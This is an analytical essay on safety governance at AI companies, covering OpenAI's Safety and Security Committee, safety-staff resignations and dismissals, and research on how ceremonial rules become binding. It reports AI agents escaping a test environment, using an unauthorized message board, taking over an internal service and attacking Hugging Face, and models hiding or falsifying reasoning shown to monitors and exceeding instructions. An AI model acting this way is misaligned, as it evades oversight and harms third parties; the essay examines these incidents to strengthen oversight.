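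In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to this and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute", and Altman agreed that the company had much more to do.

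The promise of computing power was hard to enforce because it set no amount for any particular year. After ten months OpenAI could still have argued that most of it was due later, but dissolving the team made that argument much weaker. Managers can't so easily put off the monitoring that OpenAI began requiring in August 2026, because it is required during each of the company's most capable training runs.

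### The resignation of a safety report author

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In October 2026 he announced in an essay in The Atlantic that he had resigned after three and a half years because AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough".

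Robinson blames OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. Under what it calls "iterative deployment", the company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026), Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

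A Chinese retelling of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, gives more detail, though in sensational language. Robinson, who had led the drafting of the current *Preparedness Framework*, wrote that staff were so busy sprinting from one launch to the next that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes. He also said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience in aircraft or nuclear reactor safety.

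If this is accurate, it is means-ends decoupling across the whole company. Staff wrote the required safety report for every launch, but the schedule left little time to act on them. Robinson is a credible witness on this point because he is partly criticizing his own work.

Robinson's most specific example concerns a training run after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had tightened its controls, but they soon failed again when a monitor raised an alarm without stopping the model. Somebody ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing a serious alert already applied, staff exceeded it by two hours. If the company introduced the limit afterward, the incident illustrates both the trial and error Robinson describes and how it can improve safeguards.

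Hindsight may have affected Robinson's judgment. Trial and error was easier to defend before a group of AI agents broke into another company, when the likely failure was a rude chatbot. On September 10, less than a month before he left, Robinson was advertising for a safety transparency editor, so he apparently still thought the work was worth doing.

Robinson wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where several independent safeguards prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster. This could help with familiar errors, such as a badly set up test environment. It would help less with dangers that nobody understands yet, because nuclear engineers can draw on decades of experience with how reactors fail. Robinson seems to accept this. He argues that before companies build much stronger models, they need a new science of how to make models behave safely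 when nobody is watching.

### Three dismissals after an outside investigation

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's program on safety cases, its planned safety documentation for large training runs.

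OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific violations. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

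The three gave different accounts of the reason. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates for AI whistleblowers. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

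On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They deny that they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders or leaked to The Information, which had reported on September 1 that Astra was harder to monitor. They argue that its article undermined their own efforts to get companies to limit such models.

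As for the email, they write that the executive had given Wang access to an inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. They also mention a rumor about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

OpenAI's explanation and Korbak's could both be true. The company might have fired him for how he communicated with METR and regard what he told METR as mishandled information. The main question is then what the rules were at the time. OpenAI said the three broke "clear policies", while Korbak and colleagues write that the company was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along. The messages in question and a dated copy of those policies would do much to settle this. OpenAI may have good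 reasons not to publish them, such as privacy or security, but its Safety and Security Committee could read them and announce its conclusions.

Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, made a similar point. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reported that he did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but argued that the public needed to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. Achiam had testified in May that his OpenAI stake was worth more than $50 million, so he had a financial reason to say nothing.

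METR had published its report in late August, so the dismissals did not stop its investigation, but they could weaken later ones. Outside evaluators depend on employees to explain what the documents leave out, and employees will say less if they don't know what could get them fired. Korbak and colleagues report that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak. The group asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations and to keep its promise to give auditors a place inside the company. Altman had endorsed "employee-like access" for evaluators on September 12, less than three weeks before the dismissals.

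A company also must be able to dismiss safety staff who actually leak secrets, particularly when those secrets could help someone build a dangerous model. Evidence of retaliation would be stronger if OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct by employees outside safety work. Neither OpenAI nor the three researchers made this comparison in their October statements.

### Doubts about unreleased models

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models.

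The sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, a reviewer could follow every step of a safety review and still reach the wrong conclusion. Employees who knew what releasing the models would involve feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". It also said it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

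Mills had enough sources that the report is unlikely to reflect one person's grievance. But "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. The report also doesn't describe any particular review that executives skipped or overruled. The employees feared what executives would do next. The companies had not released the models, which is the result an effective review would produce if the models were unsafe.

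Holding back a model's release doesn't remove the danger. The model that broke into Hugging Face was also unreleased. A debate about whether the public should have a model can distract from whether employees should be using it.

### Accounts from other companies

OpenAI appears in most of these episodes, but this doesn't show that it reviews its models less carefully than its rivals do. A lawsuit brought by one of its founders put former executives under oath and made their disagreements public. Campbell, one of the witnesses against OpenAI, agreed under cross-examination that its approach to safety was better than xAI's, but she called this her "speculative opinion", and former xAI employees would be better able to judge.

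At Anthropic, the best-known account comes from Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI researching pre-training, the first stage of building a model. His resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). He warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. His warning concerns the whole industry's direction and could apply even to a company that followed its review process perfectly.

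Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that month that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He still worked there, so unlike Coxon he risked his standing with his employer. But Anthropic's chief executive was also calling for a slower pace, which probably made it easier for Hubinger to say this.

Other failures at these companies became known because the companies disclosed them. Robinson's essay mentions that Anthropic had admitted accidentally turning off some of its safeguards through a configuration error. Anthropic and Meta also reported autonomous cyberattacks of their own after the Hugging Face breach, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). A company that discloses more failures can look worse than one that hides them, so the number of known incidents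 is a poor basis for ranking developers.

In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of the assessments it used to check product changes for privacy and social risks. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. Former employees worried that risky changes would get less scrutiny, while Meta said that people would still examine new and complicated issues. The assessments covered changes to products such as Instagram, so this is little evidence of how Meta tests its most capable models.

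Money can affect who speaks. When Robinson's essay appeared, some commenters demanded that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience disclose how much stock they own and have sold. This would help readers judge a critic's motives, though not in a simple way. Critics who still own shares lose money if their criticism hurts the company, so those who have sold can speak more freely.

People who have seen a safety review work well rarely have a reason to describe it in public. If a team finds a serious flaw and delays a launch by two weeks to fix it, nobody resigns and no reporter hears about it. The News International reported that, in the weeks before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI cancelled its latest model because of safety problems found during testing, but it is much easier to find accounts of his resignation than of the testers' work. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI director, did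 testify that in his experience the company had not put profit over safety, but he helps oversee its safety work.

Bad safety reviews can also go unreported. Nondisclosure agreements kept some ethics staff from talking to Ali and colleagues, and the three dismissals may make OpenAI's staff more cautious. An independent investigator could reduce both problems by choosing ten launches at random and interviewing everyone who took part in their reviews, including those who were satisfied.

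## How ceremonial structures become binding

According to Mira Murati, OpenAI's deployment safety board reviewed one model only because she happened to check with the company's top lawyer, which suggests that the review process was not dependable. Sociologists use the term recoupling for how a ceremonial structure comes to govern what an organization actually does. Meyer and Rowan treated the gap between rules and practice as fairly stable, but later researchers found organizations where it closed, sometimes against the wishes of the people who had created it.

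### Hiring people who believe in the rules

András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes one such case. A government agency in a post-Communist country was under outside pressure to allocate money through a formal budgeting system. Its established managers distrusted the system, so they adopted it on paper and kept dividing the money at their own discretion.

To keep up the appearance, the agency's managers hired people to run the calculations and produce the documents. These employees believed in the system. As they gained influence and the older managers lost it, the agency began to set its real budgets the way its rules said it should, and the managers lost their discretion.

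Tilcsik used quantitative data as well as interviews, so his account doesn't rest only on what employees said about themselves. But it covers one agency, in a country where a new generation of officials was replacing the old one. The believers might have gained influence more slowly, or not at all, in an organization with stable leadership.

Managers who expect a ceremonial structure to become binding can also prevent it. They can hire people who don't care about the rules, keep employees who do care away from decisions, or reorganize those employees' teams before they gain influence. Ali and colleagues' interviews with ethics staff suggest that frequent reorganizations can have this effect even if nobody intends it.

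### A principal who enforced the rules

A ceremonial rule can become real much faster if someone in charge starts enforcing it. *The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett 2010) reports on two years of observation at an urban elementary school. The school had officially embraced accountability, the idea that schools should answer for how teachers teach and what students learn, but its teachers had been free to run their classrooms as they saw fit.

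A new principal took accountability literally. She monitored classrooms closely and expected teachers to work as the policy described. Teachers had long relied on their own routines, and no longer knew what counted as doing the job well. They called the result "turmoil", and many came to see the principal as an opponent.

The accountability rule existed before the principal enforced it. Teachers had been comfortable with it as long as nobody inspected their work, and the conflict began when somebody did. A manager who sees staff resist a newly enforced rule may therefore conclude that the rule is bad, even though staff would show some of that resistance to any rule that ended their autonomy.

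Enforcement of this kind depends heavily on one person, who may leave, give up or decide to protect the staff instead. *Instantiated Recoupling in Principals' Enactment of Teacher Evaluations* (Duncan and Everitt, 2022) describes principals who protected their staff. State law required them to evaluate teachers, and the evaluations caused a lot of stress. To reduce it, principals often let teachers put on a "dog and pony show", and sometimes helped. Teachers taught as the district wanted during the formal evaluation and then returned to their usual methods, so the policy would have seemed to be working to anyone who saw only the evaluations.

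### Promises to regulators

Outside inspection can create pressure that does not depend on a particular manager. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Some facilities used this policy and committed to policing themselves. Short and Toffel asked which of them followed through.

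Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

Close inspection helped, and explicit threats did not. Short and Toffel's explanation is that a company may have its own reasons to obey the law, which enforcement can either support or crowd out. Regular inspections remind managers that compliance matters, and inspections of competitors reassure them that rivals are not saving money by cheating. A manager who makes a promise only to escape a penalty has little reason to keep it once the threat is gone. A simpler explanation is that the facilities that volunteered were better run to begin with, a problem that also affected the studies of voluntary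 risk committees at banks.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Toffel and Short, 2008), suggests how the process could reverse. It found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of self-policing facilities that had clean records. These were also the facilities where self-policing seemed to work, so the regulators were apparently relaxing in the right places. But if close inspection helps companies keep their promises, a regulator that rewards every promise with fewer inspections will weaken later promises.

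In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky reports that Short thinks activists can provide "another set of eyeballs" in addition to government inspectors. But activists usually lack an inspector's right to enter the building, so they can only check what a company or its employees let them see.

### Banks and the Equator Principles

Campaigners had more influence than usual over project finance, in which banks lend for a dam, mine or power plant and the project's income repays the loan. Public opposition can stop such a project and leave the bank with a loss. In the early 2000s, campaign groups criticized the lending of four large banks: ABN AMRO, Barclays, Citigroup and WestLB. In June 2003, those banks and six others launched the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for managing the social and environmental risks of the projects they financed.

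*Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) studied the Equator Principles, a standard for project finance, using 42 interviews with bankers, campaigners and others and more than 750 documents published between 2003 and 2010. Joining the standard was easy. One campaigner complained that a bank only had to issue a press release. By May 2012, 77 institutions had joined, and since 2006 the principles had covered about 80 percent of cross-border project finance.

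At first the banks mostly talked about how many of them had signed up and why it was good for business, while campaigners accused them of "greenwash". From about 2007, the banks talked more about putting the principles into practice. They described new procedures and promised better training and public reporting, roughly what their critics had been demanding. Haack and colleagues see this as moral entrapment, because the banks answered criticism with more specific promises, which critics could then check.

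The promises also created jobs, because somebody had to handle compliance with the principles. Some of the people who did this work wanted their banks to go further. One described having a "mediating role", carrying campaigners' demands into the bank. Bankers first told the campaigners that greater transparency was impossible, but some years later they realized that they could provide it and might even benefit. Several interviewees compared the principles to a Trojan horse that had brought sustainability specialists into the banks. The agency Tilcsik studied had acquired its believers in much the same way.

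The study is much better evidence of what banks said than of what they did. Haack and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of change within individual banks. The Trojan horse story appeared in only two of the public documents, and consultants and sustainability staff have reason to like a story that credits them. Comments from banks that had refused to join are harder to dismiss. Their representatives said they feared the principles "may get out of control", so they apparently believed that signing would eventually restrict what they could do.

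Banks that had signed the principles could still avoid the restrictions. Interviewees described banks that created new risk categories, such as B+, to avoid placing a project in the strictest one. Others restructured a loan as ordinary corporate finance, which the principles did not cover. The imaginary AI company's product team could relabel its model in the same way. When a company decides which cases its own commitment covers, the commitment can fail without anyone noticing.

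### First step or delaying tactic

Researchers disagree about whether to welcome promises that a company is not yet keeping. Penttilä's *Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts* describes corporate responsibility aspirations as including goals and ideals that the organization "cannot yet live up to". An example would be an AI company's pledge to have outsiders test every model, made before it had arranged for anyone to do so.

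The best-known defense of such talk is *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), by Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen. They argue that a gap between words and actions is not necessarily bad and can stimulate improvement. They see talk about responsibility as a kind of action because it gives employees and critics a standard they can invoke. If everyone condemned a company as soon as it fell short, managers would learn to promise only what they already do. Haack and colleagues similarly suggest that stricter entry rules for the Equator Principles might have limited membership to a small group of banks.

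A promise may instead satisfy the people who would otherwise demand action. It can also discourage employees who took it seriously. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a theoretical article, argues that a company's ambitious language draws scrutiny from its employees, and that if managers keep repeating the language while practice stays the same, the tension leads employees to disengage. The article recommends a style of communication that leaves room for open disagreement.

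Both sides have evidence collected over several years. The agency Tilcsik studied is the best case for patience, because a structure that began there as a pretense later governed real budgets. The Equator Principles offer weaker support, because the banks clearly moved toward their critics' language but may not have changed their conduct.

The incentive plans that Westphal and Zajac studied support the skeptics, because companies that adopted plans without using them continued not to use them, and the plans seemed to reduce the pressure for other reforms. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox reached a similar conclusion about Responsible Care, a program in which US chemical companies promised to improve their environmental performance. They found no evidence that members improved faster than other companies in the industry, and some evidence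 that members improved more slowly. The program had no real penalties for members that did nothing.

In the general media and trade journals that Haack and colleagues analyzed, the share of articles about the Equator Principles that were negative fell from 65 percent in 2004 to 31 percent in 2010. This decline could mean that the banks had improved or that journalists had accepted promises of improvement. Finding out would require comparing the loans that banks made and refused before and after joining with those of similar banks that never joined.

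A permanent network of campaigners monitored the banks' lending and met with them repeatedly, whereas investors seem not to have followed up on the unused incentive plans. The agency had employees whose work depended on the budgeting system, while an unused bonus plan needs no staff. Aspirational talk seems most likely to lead to action if it gives a job to people who want it to succeed, or if outsiders keep checking on it.

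A ceremonial structure also has to remain in force to become binding. By the logic of moral entrapment, Anthropic's promise to pause should have become harder to abandon each year, but Anthropic escaped it by openly withdrawing the promise instead of breaking it.

### When a binding rule does harm

Even after recoupling has brought practice into line with policy, the policy can still fail to achieve its purpose, a problem called means-ends decoupling. One campaign group described a bank that had financed 20 projects under the Equator Principles and declined 66 others. The principles may have changed many of those decisions, but "Incredibly, no one knows", the group wrote, whether any of the decisions had improved social or environmental outcomes. The people who gain power through a new structure may also have their own aims, as Pernell and colleagues suspected of bank risk officers.

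Enforcement also reduces goodwill. The teachers Hallett observed had to give up methods they trusted, and *The Irony of Accountability* (Trinidad, 2023) describes a policy that was meant to improve performance but reduced people's motivation. In AI companies, the people most affected can easily find work elsewhere. If strict reviews drive engineers to a rival with looser ones, the company loses staff and the public gains little safety. If the reviews are slow and badly designed, the first people to leave may be the safety researchers who know how to improve them.

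### What an AI company would need

None of these researchers studied an AI developer, so applying their findings to one is inference. AI companies also move faster. The Equator banks took about four years to start talking seriously about implementation, and in that time an AI company may release a dozen models and rewrite its framework twice.

A company that wants its reviews to become binding should probably start with the people who run them. Tilcsik's case suggests hiring reviewers who care about the result, keeping them together for several years, and giving them control over something other teams need, such as permission to begin a training run. OpenAI has a poor record on this. It dissolved its Superalignment team after ten months, and its dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may discourage employees who bring outsiders' demands into the company. Korbak, METR's technical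 contact at OpenAI, had a job much like that of the bank employee with the "mediating role".

Senior managers would have to enforce the rules on ordinary launches as well as high-profile ones. Otherwise product teams could treat reviews the way Duncan and Everitt's teachers treated evaluations, running a careful process for the flagship model and a hurried one for everything else. Managers should expect complaints when enforcement begins, and they will need to distinguish objections to lost freedom from objections that a test is useless. They could let engineers take objections about a test to an independent panel while still requiring them to run it.

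Short and Toffel's results suggest that outside inspection should cover every major developer at once. A company that knew its rivals were also being inspected would have less reason to cite competition when abandoning a commitment, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause commitment. Among current regulators, the EU's AI Office comes closest to having the powers to do this. A board cannot monitor rival companies, but it can apply some of the pressure within its own, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may have begun to do.

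Promises should be specific enough for outsiders to notice when a company breaks them, as xAI's 50 percent limit on lying was. They should also be slow to repeal. If a company had to give six months' notice before dropping a safeguard, critics would have time to object.

Even these conditions may not be enough for a company that has often broken its own rules. In Short and Toffel's study, facilities with poor records were the least likely to keep a promise to police themselves. A regulator would probably do better to inspect such a developer's next few releases directly than to accept another framework.

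## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee from announcement to approval rights

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. Since October 2025, the committee has had the right to approve the company's safety decisions, under an agreement that California's attorney general can enforce in court. Its formal power has grown at each stage, but there is much less public evidence of how it has used that power.

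### From advice to oversight

OpenAI announced the committee in the same month that it dissolved its Superalignment team. Altman led it with three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it’s charting a "path to AGI"*. Its first task was to review OpenAI's safety practices. Altman's membership may have helped get its recommendations adopted, but the committee could not independently check him while he helped run it. At this stage, it could advise OpenAI but had no known power to stop a launch.

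Altman left the committee in September 2024, and OpenAI made it an independent board committee that could delay releases. The Verge's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* compared it with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions about user content. OpenAI's committee is less independent because it consists of OpenAI directors, while none of the Oversight Board's members are Meta directors. However, directors have a legal authority over management that an outside panel lacks.

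Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers in a resolution dated September 15, 2024, but did not publish it, so outsiders could not tell how much power the committee had gained.

### The agreements with two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder with no oversight of the business, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. Under the final version, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new for-profit company.

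The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on October 27, requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. They therefore cannot defend a risky launch by pointing to the profits, as directors of an ordinary company could. The rule still leaves them discretion, because the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, which is broader than avoiding harm. A director could sincerely argue that an early launch serves the mission by, for example, speeding up medical research.

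The company and the nonprofit must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. The memorandum defines this right partly by reference to the unpublished resolution and to "current practice" before the restructuring. The attorney general receives the contract, but the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether every launch needs the committee's approval or the committee steps in only when it chooses to.

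The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". This protects against badly chosen thresholds, and against disputes over wording like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because the committee does not have to show that a model has broken a rule. The clause mentions halting releases but not training or internal tests. The approval right may cover training and internal tests, since the committee oversees the development of OpenAI's models as well as their deployment.

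The chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information that board regularly gets, plus anything else it receives about AI safety. This stops the company's directors from withholding that information from him. But if managers don't tell the directors about a problem, the clause doesn't require anyone to tell him either.

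The company must give the nonprofit the staff, research access and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. On paper, this gives the committee a strong claim to its own experts if it asks for them.

Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, so OpenAI cannot withdraw unilaterally, whereas Anthropic could unilaterally drop its promise to pause. But only the attorney general can enforce the agreement against OpenAI, so a worried employee could not sue under it. The clause on halting releases may also have a weakness, since it requires the nonprofit to give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority but doesn't mention the attorney general's consent.

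Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained very similar commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls the committee "a critical decision maker" on safety. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

The restructuring strengthened the committee but weakened the nonprofit it belongs to. Not For Private Gain called the approval right the most important improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, but the overall result a significant downgrade from the nonprofit's earlier control over the whole business. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee, and that its effect would depend on who joined it, how active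 they were and how they were connected to OpenAI.

### Delays requested and a model withheld

The best public evidence of the committee's work is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. Not For Private Gain quotes the trial transcript, in which he said the committee had formally requested model delays twice, and that its questions or requests for more data before a final review had held up releases on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

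This is sworn evidence that the committee has changed launch dates. The delays caused by questions are especially informative because they suggest that OpenAI waited for answers instead of treating the review as a formality. A request for more data would probably not have delayed the launch at the hypothetical company whose committee heard about it three days beforehand.

But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and he didn't say in his testimony which models it delayed, for how long or why. A two-month delay with a rival about to launch could hurt OpenAI far more than a two-day delay to finish a report. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee's authority, or because it hasn't yet asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. Some of the delays may also predate the 2025 agreements, in which case the agreements didn't cause them.

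The committee's part in the launches that followed is harder to trace. CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) reported that the committee has the final say on releases, including GPT-6 Astra's. This describes the committee's authority but not how the committee used it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra launched on September 3, covers the model's tests, safeguards and weaknesses but does not mention the committee.

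On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

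Withholding the model hurt OpenAI, which had planned to release it in October and announced the decision the day before its developer conference. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some users said they would switch to Anthropic. OpenAI's decision to withhold the model anyway is good evidence that its safety testing can stop a launch.

There is no public evidence that the committee took part in the decision. Jackson describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral" on OpenAI's part and does not mention the committee. Managers may have cancelled the model before it reached the committee, or the committee's objections may have led them to cancel it. The committee could also have influenced the decision without acting, if managers expected it to refuse. A dated record of who first recommended withholding the model and when the committee saw the test results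 would distinguish between these possibilities.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

The committee's best-known powers concern releases, but OpenAI's most serious known safety failure involved a model it never intended to release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 describes several earlier warnings.

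| Date in 2026 | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled incidents in early July were still unaware of the message board |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to the evaluation | On-call staff advised that it did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, which had crashed | Staff revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
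| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
| July 19 | A new alert pointed to the agents | Staff began stopping the evaluation |
| July 20 | Evidence linked the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public on July 21 |

Staff noticed the danger at least three times before the attack, so detection was only part of the problem. The people who saw the first signs and the people who could have stopped the tests did not have the same information. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

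OpenAI's disclosures about the committee's role cover the period after the attack. When OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on July 21, it said it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and how they affected research. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident. On July 28, OpenAI promised to go over the matter with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group, under the *Preparedness Framework*, after the review. The technical report confirms that the investigation and the resulting changes went through OpenAI's "established safety governance processes", but it doesn't include what the committee asked or decided.

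OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May, June or early July. The committee probably did not know about the message board, since the leaders responsible for incident response did not. If so, its members are not to blame for failing to act on that warning, but their oversight did nothing to prevent the attack. The chair's right to see what the company's directors see could have helped only if someone had told the directors.

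OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. These changes address the failure in June, when on-call staff let the evaluation continue. The technical report lists four changes to incident response, but none specifies when staff must inform the committee. OpenAI could require staff to tell the chair within a day whenever a model gets out of its test environment, even if it harms no one.

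OpenAI quickly disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, one day after discovering it. Further details came more slowly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions on July 23, and the full report took another month. Representative Greg Casar called the company's August 31 reply to his questions "insufficient", partly because OpenAI had not released the logs. Jackson also criticized the company for apparently waiting weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. OpenAI may therefore have disclosed the Hugging Face attack promptly partly because the victim had already announced it.

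### What investigators could learn

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation of the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, campaigners' critical review on the first anniversary of the restructuring. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

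California's investigation could reveal the most about the committee. Bonta's office enforces the state's AI act and is also a party to the memorandum, so it has two legal grounds for asking what happened. It already has a right to the approval contract and to regular meetings with senior executives. Investigators could compare the dates of the warnings with the committee's minutes and briefing papers to find out whether members received bad news or only reassurance.

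The investigation also tests whether Attorney General Bonta's office is keeping "a close eye" on OpenAI, as he said in 2025 it would. If the office checks only that the committee exists and has the right members, it will repeat the mistake of the judges who accepted grievance procedures without examining them. Suing OpenAI over the memorandum would be a strong sign that the agreement has force, but Bonta might also get changes by threatening to sue, and the public might never hear about it.

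### Part-time members and overlapping boards

Not For Private Gain questions whether the committee has the resources to oversee OpenAI properly, because its members are part-time directors and there is no public evidence that the nonprofit has given them dedicated staff. The nonprofit had hired people to run its grants and general operations but still had no chief executive by September 2026.

Without technical staff of its own, the committee would rely mainly on the company's employees for information about their own employer. OpenAI can reply that the committee doesn't need a research department because it can question the company's employees who work on safety, about 200 people at the time of the trial. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company does AI research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit makes grants. That division of work is sensible for running tests,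 but it leaves the committee poorly placed to check them. Two or three technical staff who answered only to the committee could read test reports and incident logs between meetings.

Critics also object that nearly the same people run the nonprofit and the company it is supposed to control. Two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides which directors qualify. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

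Overlap may help the committee spot problems that an outsider would miss, because its directors know the business, but it also makes the hardest decisions harder. A director who wants to halt a valuable model may have to defend that choice to colleagues who answer to investors. After the nonprofit's directors fired Altman in 2023, he returned within days and several of them left. Their successors have stronger legal powers, but that outcome may discourage them from using those powers.

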